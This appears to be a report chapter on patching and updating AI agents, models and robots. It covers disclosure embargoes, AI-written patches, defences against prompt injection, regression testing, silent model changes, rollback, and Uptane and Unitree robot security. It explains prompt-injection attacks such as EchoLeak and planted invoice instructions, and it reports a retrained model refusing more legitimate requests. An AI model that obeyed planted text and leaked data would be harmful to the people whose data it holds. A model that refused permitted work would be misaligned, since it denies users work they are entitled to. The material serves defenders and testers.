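An embargo protects users only while nobody outside the group knows about the flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, doubts that embargoes still work for open-source software. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, a website began receiving probes related to the flaw. Willison reports that Madhavapeddy would normally have expected a few days. Automated probes are common, so the timing could be a coincidence. But *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes stronger evidence from Madhavapeddy, whose own agents found the exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw.

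Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while maintainers wait, and AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, now releases fixes straight away, after removing unnecessary detail from their descriptions. He also wrote the kernel's new rules on security bugs. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that these rules tell developers to treat flaws found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find them at once. The kernel still has a private channel for urgent, easily exploited flaws that affect many users, and asks people not to publish exploit code, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*.

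Other developers object. One argued in the kernel mailing-list thread *Documentation* that even if anyone could find a flaw, hardly anyone has, and publishing it attracts attention. Stanley (2026) lists a related argument that public AI services are slow and expensive, and that someone with enough time and money could find any flaw, though he himself advises avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary.

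The disagreement is largely about how often other people find the same flaw. Suppose an embargo lasts 58 days, as it did for PHP. If outsiders find a given flaw about once a year on average, the chance that someone finds it during the embargo is 1 − exp(−58/365), or 15%. If they find it about once every 30 days, the chance is 86%. The higher rate seems more realistic for popular open-source code that many people are examining with the same few models, so a long embargo is hard to defend there. A few days of secrecy can still be worthwhile if the maintainers use them to finish the fix.

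Yves-Alexis Perez complained to Tarreau that when security fixes are released quietly, without a label, people who package software for others miss them. Greg KH (2026), another kernel developer, replied that new European reporting duties would eventually supply a list. Until then, a company that delays ordinary updates but hurries security fixes may be unable to tell them apart.

### Patches written by AI

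Maintainers could get fixes sooner by having AI write them. The largest public test was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws in open-source programs, and seven teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them.

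Critics of such tests question what they count as a repair. A grader typically checks that the reported attack fails and that the program passes its existing tests. A patch can pass both checks but block only one particular input, leaving the underlying mistake in place, or break a feature that no test covers. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu re-examined AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, most of them ordinary bugs. Of the patches that had passed, 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests, and 29.6% made the program behave differently from the human fix. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, but someone has to review it to find out.

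Meta's AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws in C and C++ programs, checks patches more strictly. It runs the patched program on many more random inputs and compares its behaviour with that of a version fixed by a human. This works for a benchmark, but a maintainer facing a new flaw has no human fix to compare with.

Grading can also go wrong when an existing test is faulty. In the case of OpenClaw's username flaw, the test required the unsafe behaviour, so an automatic grader would have rejected the correct patch and accepted one that left the flaw in place. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but that doesn't correct faulty tests. The maintainer of rclone already uses AI to sort reports and propose fixes, but he still spends a huge amount of time on the work.

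### Fast updates and bad updates

In its notice, the University of Toronto gave two reasonable pieces of advice that conflict. It told OpenClaw users to install the new version, but it also told people to turn off automatic downloads from npm and review every package first, because attackers had taken over several npm packages in late 2025. An automatic updater installs a hostile release, such as the tampered version of Amazon Q, as quickly as a good one. Updates can also cause harm by mistake, as in July 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

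The same exponential model applies to this risk. If a publisher withdraws a bad release after one day, 39% of users will already have installed it when *τ* is two days, but only 3% when *τ* is 30 days. If every user waited a day before installing new releases, none would have installed it.

Whether the company should wait a day before installing a release depends on the release. Let *q* be the chance that the release is harmful and that someone discovers this within a day, and *p* the chance that an attacker uses the old flaw against the company during that day. If a harmful release and the old flaw would each give an attacker control of the agent, the harm is similar, and waiting makes sense only if *q* is greater than *p*. For a release that only adds features, *p* is close to zero, so the company loses little by waiting. For a fix to a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, *p* is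 probably much larger than *q* when exploits appear within a day or so, and the company should install the fix at once.

A company can reduce the risks of patching late and of installing a bad update by updating in stages. It installs the fix on one copy of the agent, runs that copy on routine tasks for an hour, and then updates the rest automatically unless something fails. An hour of testing would catch an update that crashes, but could easily miss a malicious one. Until the fix is installed everywhere, the company can turn off the affected feature. OpenClaw users could protect themselves from CVE-2026-25253 before updating by opening the control page in a separate browser profile and not visiting other websites in that profile.

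OpenClaw's advisories arrived at an average of six a day in early 2026, too many for any company to handle one by one. Anyone running it had to accept automatic updates, keep it away from anything valuable, or switch to a harness with fewer connections and fewer flaws. For the office assistant, which opens everyone's mail, a smaller harness would have been the safest choice.

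## Updating the model and its instructions

The office assistant's model sometimes obeys a stranger's email, even if the harness is small and has no known bugs. Nobody can fix that by correcting a line of code, but the provider can retrain the model, and the company can change the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, or take away a permission. Any of these changes can affect tasks that worked before, so the company has to test the whole assistant again.

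### Why there is no faulty line

OpenClaw's control page leaked login tokens because its code lacked a check, and the developers fixed it by adding one. Suppose the office assistant opens an invoice containing an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and it does so. The model computed that action using billions of weights. It uses largely the same weights when an employee asks it to forward an invoice, so the provider can't simply delete the ones that caused the mistake.

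The assistant should sometimes follow instructions in a document, such as when an employee asks it to follow the steps in a travel policy. The model has to judge whose instructions to follow in each situation, and it learned to do this from examples in training. More examples can improve its judgement, but nobody can list every situation and check what the model does in each one.

### Four ways to repair behaviour

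The times in this table are rough, and they start when someone has decided what to change.

| Repair | Time to deploy | What it may break | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Any other behaviour, including willingness to do legitimate tasks | Attacks unlike those in the training examples |
| Changing the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Tasks that depended on the old wording | Text that the model gives more weight than the prompt |
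| Adding an input or output filter | Minutes for a fixed rule, longer for a trained classifier | Genuine messages that resemble attacks | New wording, or a route the filter doesn't cover |
| Removing a permission | Minutes | Every task that needs the permission | Another permission with a similar effect |

Retraining is the only one of the four that changes the model itself, and it can help a great deal. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had built. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But retraining can have side effects. In Anthropic's tests of requests related to hacking, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet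 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A company that rents its model has to wait for the provider to retrain it, and then gets whatever else the provider changed.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. Providers often update it as a stopgap. Anthropic largely dealt with some weaknesses in its June 2026 models by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and left fixing them through training for later releases. A company that connects its own harness to the same model doesn't receive that prompt, so it has to write its own fix.

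A prompt can't replace training, because other text the model reads may still influence it more. Recent models' resistance to attacks seems to come mainly from their weights. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and that the models still resisted with the system prompt cut to almost nothing. A new prompt can also break other tasks. If the company tells the assistant to ignore all instructions in documents, the assistant may stop following the travel policy.

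Filters outside the model check what goes in or comes out. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can block a newly discovered attack by changing a configuration, such as adding a rule against a text pattern, faster than it can retrain anything. Google then generates variants of the attack, trains its classifiers on some of them, and tests the classifiers on the rest. It measures improvement by running the same simulated attacks with the new defence on and off.

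VentureBeat reports a similar comparison for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since replaced. Attackers given 200 tries succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. Filters also stop some genuine messages. At a company that receives 10,000 messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would hold back 100.

Removing a permission is the surest repair because it works even when the model has been fooled. If the assistant has no way to send email, no wording can make it send one. It may still be able to invite an outsider to a meeting and put confidential text in the invitation, so the company also has to look for other ways it could leak that text. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies of coding agents and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. They called for research into enforceable limits on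 agents' authority.

When someone discovers a serious new attack, the company can remove the affected permission the same day and add a filter while it does the slower work of retraining the model. It can restore the permission once the retrained model has passed its tests, but for an action such as paying invoices, it may be better not to restore it.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a company's mail and files much as the office assistant does. An attacker sent an email containing instructions. When Copilot read them, they could make it collect private data and put that data in a web address that led to the attacker's server. The victim didn't have to click on anything. According to Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, the attack got past Copilot's prompt-injection classifier and its protection against suspicious links.

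The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and published an advisory in June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used it. Customers had nothing to install, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* describes the advisory as purely for transparency.

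Microsoft's fix reached every customer at once, but it took about four months, during which customers did not know they were exposed. They then had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that it worked. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the official record, gives the affected version as a dash, so a scanner that compares version numbers cannot use it to check for the flaw.

EchoLeak could have a CVE and a fix because it was a specific way to get data out of one product, but the general tendency of models to follow planted text has neither. Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen other products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops this kind of theft. An assistant that handles mail needs access to private data and has to read text that may come from an attacker, so its owner should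 concentrate on restricting how it can send data out.

### Attack rates in 2026

Published success rates for prompt injection in 2026 range from zero to 99%, largely because researchers measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least occasionally. The *INFUSE* benchmark (2026) averages results over many models, including some older ones, and uses another model to judge whether each attack worked.

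OpenAI publishes figures on how often prompt-injection attacks succeed against its own models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded far more often. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) shows the same gap in the October figures for GPT-6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate was low in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan.

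The hardest test came from Google DeepMind in November. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had cooperating AI agents revise their attacks up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. The planted text asked for something harmless but unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading in a scenario where the user books a tutoring session. A model would pass this test by keeping to its user's instructions, but not by resisting only when an action looks dangerous.

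| Source | Model | What the rate measures | Attackers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, from Claude Opus 4.5 (best) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (worst) | Single attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Average of many models | Attacked runs | 19.6% |
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with outside content | 3.77% |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with outside content | 2.87% |
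| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts | 99% |

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's filters, so their 34% isn't the rate that users of Google's products face. In a separate test with the filters on, a different attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 tries at each. The results for the three open-weight models are more worrying for a company that runs one on its own servers, because the company has to supply any filters itself.

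Models have become better at resisting known attacks. Less than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models. But the agents that successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios were running the same model, so progress in models also gives attackers better tools.

### A model change, step by step

If the provider offers a new version of the office assistant's model with better resistance to prompt injection, the company should at first change only the model, not its instructions. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of update because nobody can tell which change caused a new problem.

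The company begins with regression tests, a fixed set of tasks that the assistant should still handle correctly. The set includes ordinary requests, such as booking a meeting, and emails with planted instructions. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding fresh tasks each time, and proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes the agent's decisions:

*D* = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

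An outcome here is a type of decision, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or approving an action. If the two versions produce different outcomes on 40 of 1,000 requests, *D* is 4%. Someone then reads those 40 cases, because some of the differences may be improvements. *D* doesn't count cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both count as answering, so the company also has to score the answers for correctness.

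Some of the 40 differences may be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question. The company should therefore run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary between runs. It also can't safely test only the cases that look likely to go wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that identified those cases in advance for every update.

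If another model grades the answers, that model has to stay the same throughout. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders. All five updates made the grading noticeably stricter or more lenient, in no consistent direction. A company that updates its grader at the same time as its assistant may mistake a stricter grader for a worse assistant.

In the second step, the company tests the new version by replaying last month's tasks. It uses the tools' recorded replies and doesn't let the new version send or change anything. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model raised about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol.

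In a replay, if the new version searches for a different file from the one its predecessor opened, the recording contains no matching reply. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs to test another new model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that this can produce unexpected behaviour.

The company next releases the new version to a small group, say 50 of its 1,000 employees, none of whom handle payments. If each gives the assistant 20 tasks a day, the new version handles 1,000 real tasks daily. The company decides beforehand which results would stop the release, such as any message sent to an unintended recipient outside the company. If nothing goes wrong, it moves everyone to the new version and keeps the old one in case it needs to roll back.

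### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the company tries 300 attack emails on the new version and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such emails is below about 1%. For other numbers of clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

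Comparing two versions takes many more trials. Suppose the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the company needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

trials of each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A regression set of 200 tasks would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate.

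Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. In the best case, the new version fails every task that the old one failed, plus an equal number of others. About 800 shared tasks would then be enough, because the failures common to both versions no longer add noise to the comparison.

These calculations assume independent trials. If the 300 trials were ten emails sent 30 times each, and the model always treated the same email the same way, the company would have only ten independent results. The upper bound would then be 26%, not 1%.

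Attackers cause a more serious problem, because they can see which emails fail, rewrite them and try again, rather than picking emails at random from the company's test set. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, three older Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each, and broke none. By the formula above, that gives an upper bound of about 3%, but only for these weaker attackers. Gemini 4 Argon then attacked the same scenarios and broke 13 with the same number of tries, and 34 with the full 320.

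Repetition also helps the attacker. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one works. Real attempts aren't independent, however. On Opus 4.6, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the tries had been independent, at least one would almost always have succeeded. The rate was lower evidently because some situations resist every variation of the attack, even though others allow it quickly.

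A useful test report states which attacker the testers used and how many tries it had. The company also needs to repeat its tests when much stronger attacking models appear, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### Changes under an unchanged name

A company can test a model version only if the provider keeps that version unchanged. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers publicly promise.

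| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| A published list of which version each general name currently means | 2 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the running model is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

A general name can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. A name can also refer to two models at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August 6 GPT-5.6 Sol was a new model in ChatGPT but still the July model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI disclosed this clearly, but a user who tried a task in ChatGPT and then gave it to Codex would have used two different models.

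A dated model name solves only part of the problem, because the provider may still change its filters, hidden instructions or the numerical precision at which the model runs. These changes can happen quickly. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with certain AI research without telling the user. Anthropic removed it within 48 hours of a public backlash. Filters can also differ between hosting companies. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't.

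Several studies have found that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. ChatGPT-5 was a general name, so the provider could assign it to a new version.

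The GPT-4o case is more troubling because it involved a version labelled with a date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers considered an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but they couldn't inspect OpenAI's servers, and this is a single case.

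*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found smaller changes in a manual comparison of Claude models. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and one returned JavaScript instead of Python. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Random variation could explain that last result, but a program that needs output in a fixed format will fail if the format changes, whatever the cause.

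A change in a model's answers can be a warning sign. The review of drift studies also mentions 2025 work by Zanbaghi and colleagues, who detected deliberately planted hidden behaviours by comparing a model's answers to a fixed set of questions over time. The office assistant's owner can similarly run a small regression set every night, whether or not anyone has announced an update.

Providers could promise more. For example, Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can return to the exact files it tested. Outside researchers could also do more of the checking, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage it.

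### What the European standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, covers these duties. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who put it to use and maintain it. The company that runs the office assistant is an operator, and also a developer if it adapts the system. In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The first nine rows below come from clause 5.4, on maintenance, and the rest from clause 5.2, on development.

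| Duty | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Provide security updates where possible, and notify operators | Developers | Shall |
| Deliver those updates to users | Operators | Shall |
| Have plans for risks that no update can remove | Developers | Shall |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again | Developers | Should |
| Help operators evaluate model changes, for example with previews and versioned interfaces | Developers | Should |
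| Log system and user actions | Operators | Shall |
| Analyse the logs for unwanted outputs, breaches and unexpected behaviour | Operators | Should |
| Monitor the system's internal states where this helps security | Both | Should |
| Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | Both | Should |
| Run evaluations again on released models they intend to use | Both | Shall |
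| Tell users about a model update before it happens | Operators | Shall |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings | Developers | Should |
| Be able to restore a known-good state | Operators | Should |

Much of this is also good practice for a smart meter. The requirement to plan for risks that no update can remove is especially relevant to prompt injection, because the company can respond by restricting what the assistant may do.

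The requirements are weakest where the company depends on the provider. The company has to evaluate the model and warn its staff before an update, but the provider has to notify the company only of security updates, and versioned interfaces are only recommended. A provider could meet every requirement and still change the model's behaviour the day after the company finished testing, without telling it. The company should therefore ask for fixed versions and advance notice in its contract.

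ETSI also doesn't define a "major" update. A one-sentence change to the system prompt can affect every task, even if it might not seem major. The company can avoid deciding which prompt changes are major by treating each one as a release. Its log would record the old and new text, who approved the change and why, and the results of the regression tests.

### Going back to an old model

Two weeks after the full release, the company discovers that the new version often books meetings in the wrong time zone, and it switches back to the old one. The old model's weights are unchanged, but it now has to work with memory, instructions and a tool that have changed since it was replaced. The new model has written two weeks of notes to memory, an administrator has reworded the instructions to suit the new model, and the file-search tool has a new version with new descriptions.

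If the model, instructions, tools and memory each have an old and a new state, there are 16 possible combinations. The company has tested two of them, all old and all new. Rolling back only the model produces a third, which it has not tested. A meter does not have this problem, because restoring its previous firmware image reverts everything together.

The company therefore needs to save a known-good state before each update: the model's dated name, the instructions, the filter settings, the exact version of every tool and a copy of the memory. To roll back, it should restore them as a set and rerun the regression tests. Restoring the memory discards two weeks of useful notes, so the company can set the newer notes aside and return them after review. If an attacker planted some of them, cleaning the memory becomes a separate task. The plan fails if the provider has withdrawn the old model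 or changed a remote tool that the company can't restore.

Returning to an older model also brings back its weaknesses. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded against 5.5% of targets with Opus 4.8 and 2.0% with Opus 5, so a company that returned to Opus 4.8 would be easier to attack. Rollback protection on a meter would block this kind of downgrade. The company may still prefer an assistant that gets meeting times right, but it should remove the riskier permissions, such as sending mail to outsiders, until a better version is available.

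## Updating agents in robots and vehicles

An AI agent that controls a robot or a vehicle is also an embedded device, so its maker can reuse most of the smart meter's update process. But unlike the office assistant, which can change models between two emails, a robot carrying a crate through a warehouse has to put the crate down before it can do so. A bad update can also injure someone, and the machine's parts go out of date at very different speeds.

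### Four layers with different schedules

The schedules in this table are plausible examples for a warehouse robot, not measurements.

| Layer | Job | New versions | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-control firmware | Turns a command such as "forward at 0.8 metres a second" into electric currents | Once or twice a year, after physical tests | The robot can't move or balance |
| Operating system | Runs the cameras, network connection and navigation programs | Monthly, mostly security fixes | The robot has to stop |
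| On-board model | Interprets camera images and chooses movements | Every few months | The robot stops or follows simple fixed rules |
| Remote model | Handles spoken requests and longer plans | Whenever its provider chooses | The robot can still move but can't take complicated requests |

The Chinese company Unitree divides the software of its G1 humanoid in a similar way. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports separate programs for movement, updates and conversation, all running on Linux. The conversation program connects to an outside server. The network and update programs start before the ones that control movement, which is sensible because a robot with broken motion software may still be able to download a repair.

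The schedules conflict when one layer depends on an old version of another. The G1 in the study used ROS 2, a common framework for robot programs, in a version that had been unsupported since May 2023. Moving to a supported version would probably require retesting every program that relies on it, but keeping the old one leaves any newly discovered flaws unrepaired. The provider of a remote model may also withdraw it after a year, while the motor firmware tested with it stays in use for five.

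Makers can reduce these dependencies by keeping speed limits, force limits and the emergency stop in the motor-control firmware. The limits then hold whatever commands either model sends, so a new model needs less physical testing. It still needs some, because a robot moving at a permitted speed can block a fire exit.

### One update to a warehouse robot

Suppose the maker releases a new on-board model, together with a navigation program that uses it.

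1. The robot reads the manifest and checks that the release suits its hardware, its motor firmware and its free storage.
2. It downloads the files in the background while it works.
3. It verifies the signature and the hashes.
4. It waits for a safe stationary state.
5. It switches to the storage slot that holds the new software and restarts.
6. It tests itself.
7. It confirms the new version or goes back to the old one.

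For this robot, a safe state might mean standing on its charger with the brakes on, nothing on its platform and enough battery to finish the update. It has to check these conditions again just before restarting, because a worker may load a crate while it waits, and it has to refuse new tasks until the update ends. A robot that works day and night may never happen to be idle, so the fleet's software needs a deadline after which it sends the robot to a charger.

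A humanoid falls over if its balance software stops, even when it is standing still, so it has to sit down or hang from a support before an update stops that software. Mayoral-Vilches photographed the G1 in the kind of harness that technicians use for testing and maintenance.

The maker runs behavioural regression tests before releasing an update. The robot then runs its own tests to check that the new software works with its own hardware, since its camera may be slightly crooked or its wheels worn. The robot tries its brakes, sensors and emergency stop, runs the model on a few recorded camera scenes, and then drives slowly around an empty area. If the new software does not confirm within, say, ten minutes that every test passed, a hardware timer restarts the robot from the slot holding the old software.

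Motor controllers complicate the last step, because a small chip may have room for only one firmware image. The maker can first install a navigation program that works with both the old and the new motor firmware, and update the motors only after the robot has confirmed that program. If the motor update fails and the chip recovers its old firmware, the robot can still work. But once the motor update succeeds, the robot can't safely return to a navigation program that works only with the old firmware.

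### Sending a model to 10,000 robots

A meter's firmware may take up a few megabytes or less. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is far larger:

7 × 10⁹ × 4 bits = 28 × 10⁹ bits = 3.5 gigabytes

Sending it to 10,000 robots means moving 35 terabytes. At $2 per gigabyte of mobile data, one release would cost $70,000.

If the robots work in 50 warehouses, 200 to each, the maker can send one copy of the update to a local server in each warehouse, so only 175 gigabytes cross the internet. The local server doesn't need the maker's signing key, because each robot still checks the maker's signature. The warehouse's wireless network is still a bottleneck. At a combined 300 megabits a second, sending 200 copies takes about 5.2 hours, so the robots should download over a night or two, preferably while charging.

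The maker can also send less. Firmware updates often contain only the parts that changed, but retraining a model tends to change weights throughout it. An alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without replacing it. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the maker trains two narrow matrices, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and the robot uses

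*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*W* has about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 131,072, or 0.78% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model would have about 55 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, each copy would take up 110 megabytes, and the copies for the whole fleet would total 1.1 terabytes. An adapter trained for one base model can make another behave unpredictably, so the manifest has to contain the hashes of both the adapter and its base model. Large changes in behaviour may still require a whole new model.

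Memory is another limit. Mayoral-Vilches captured a status message showing that a G1's computer had 5.1 of its 8.3 gigabytes of memory free. That would hold one 3.5-gigabyte model with some working space, but not the old and new versions together, so a robot with this hardware would have to test them one after the other.

### Uptane's two repositories

An attacker who takes over a fleet's update server could try to send malicious software to every machine at once. Uptane, the vehicle version of The Update Framework, limits this danger by using two repositories with separate keys.

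The Image repository holds the signed list of all genuine software images. It changes only when the maker releases something, so the maker can keep its most important keys offline. The Director repository decides which images each vehicle should install. It has to answer vehicles individually, so its keys are normally on a connected server.

A car contains many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). In Uptane, each ECU signs a report of the software version it is running. Uptane's *Best Practices* says the signing key should be unique to each ECU. The Director repository checks the reports against its inventory and signs a list of images to install. The Primary, the ECU that downloads updates for the others, accepts an image only if its hash appears in both the Director's list and the Image repository's list.

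| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Director and its keys | Withhold updates or assign an unsuitable but genuine image |
| Image repository's server, without its offline keys | Withhold or damage files, which the vehicle then rejects |
| Image repository's signing keys | Approve a malicious image, which the Director will not assign to any vehicle |
| Both repositories' signing keys | Install malicious software |

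Some control units are too simple to make every check. Version 1.1.0 of the Uptane standard requires Primaries to perform full verification, and other units that receive updates over the air to perform at least partial verification. Partial verification relies mainly on the Director's signature, so an attacker who has the Director's keys and controls the Primary could deceive the units that use it.

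A robot maker could use the same design, with the main computer as the Primary and the motor controllers receiving their updates through it. The robot would still need its own compatibility check, since a compromised Director might pair a genuine model with incompatible motor firmware. Uptane also can't verify the remote model, because the robot never receives an image of it.

### The Unitree findings

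On September 20, 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put Unitree robots on Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could infect others nearby. All these robots had the flaw because, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* explains, Unitree derives their firmware from one codebase. Shared code should also make it easier to repair every model, if the maker releases the fix for all of them.

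Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, had published the G1 study a day earlier. One of the keys protecting the robot's configuration was the same on every G1, and any program on the robot could read a private key used to connect to Unitree's servers. An AI tool he ran on the robot also listed "unverified update packages" as a weakness, but he did not test whether a G1 would install an altered update package.

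The study also praises the G1, giving it a B+ and describing its security architecture as probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. But some of the praise is hard to accept. One table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although Mayoral-Vilches had just recovered a hardcoded key.

His most alarming claim is that the robot works as a surveillance device, sending data to servers in China without telling its owner. The messages he captured contained battery readings, joint positions and the status of programs. Over ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 2.5 kilobits a second, which is far too little for video. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second, which doesn't match its byte count. The G1 has cameras and microphones that could record people, but the captured data does not show it sending any recordings.

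Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. Joint positions go somewhat beyond the basic data Unitree described.

Most of the missing protections would be familiar to a maker of smart meters.

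| Ordinary practice | Problem in Unitree's robots in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A separate key for each device | Built-in keys protected the Bluetooth set-up, and every G1 shared a configuration key |
| Validation of inputs | The set-up program trusted text that it received over Bluetooth |
| Limited privileges | The same program could run commands with full control of the system |
| Supported components | The G1 used a ROS 2 version that had been out of support for two years |
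| A working channel for vulnerability reports | Unitree stopped answering Makris and Finisterre |

The two researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris had also found a backdoor in the older Go1. When the backdoor became public, Unitree said its newer robots were more secure and unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Those robots did not have the backdoor, but they had the Bluetooth flaw.

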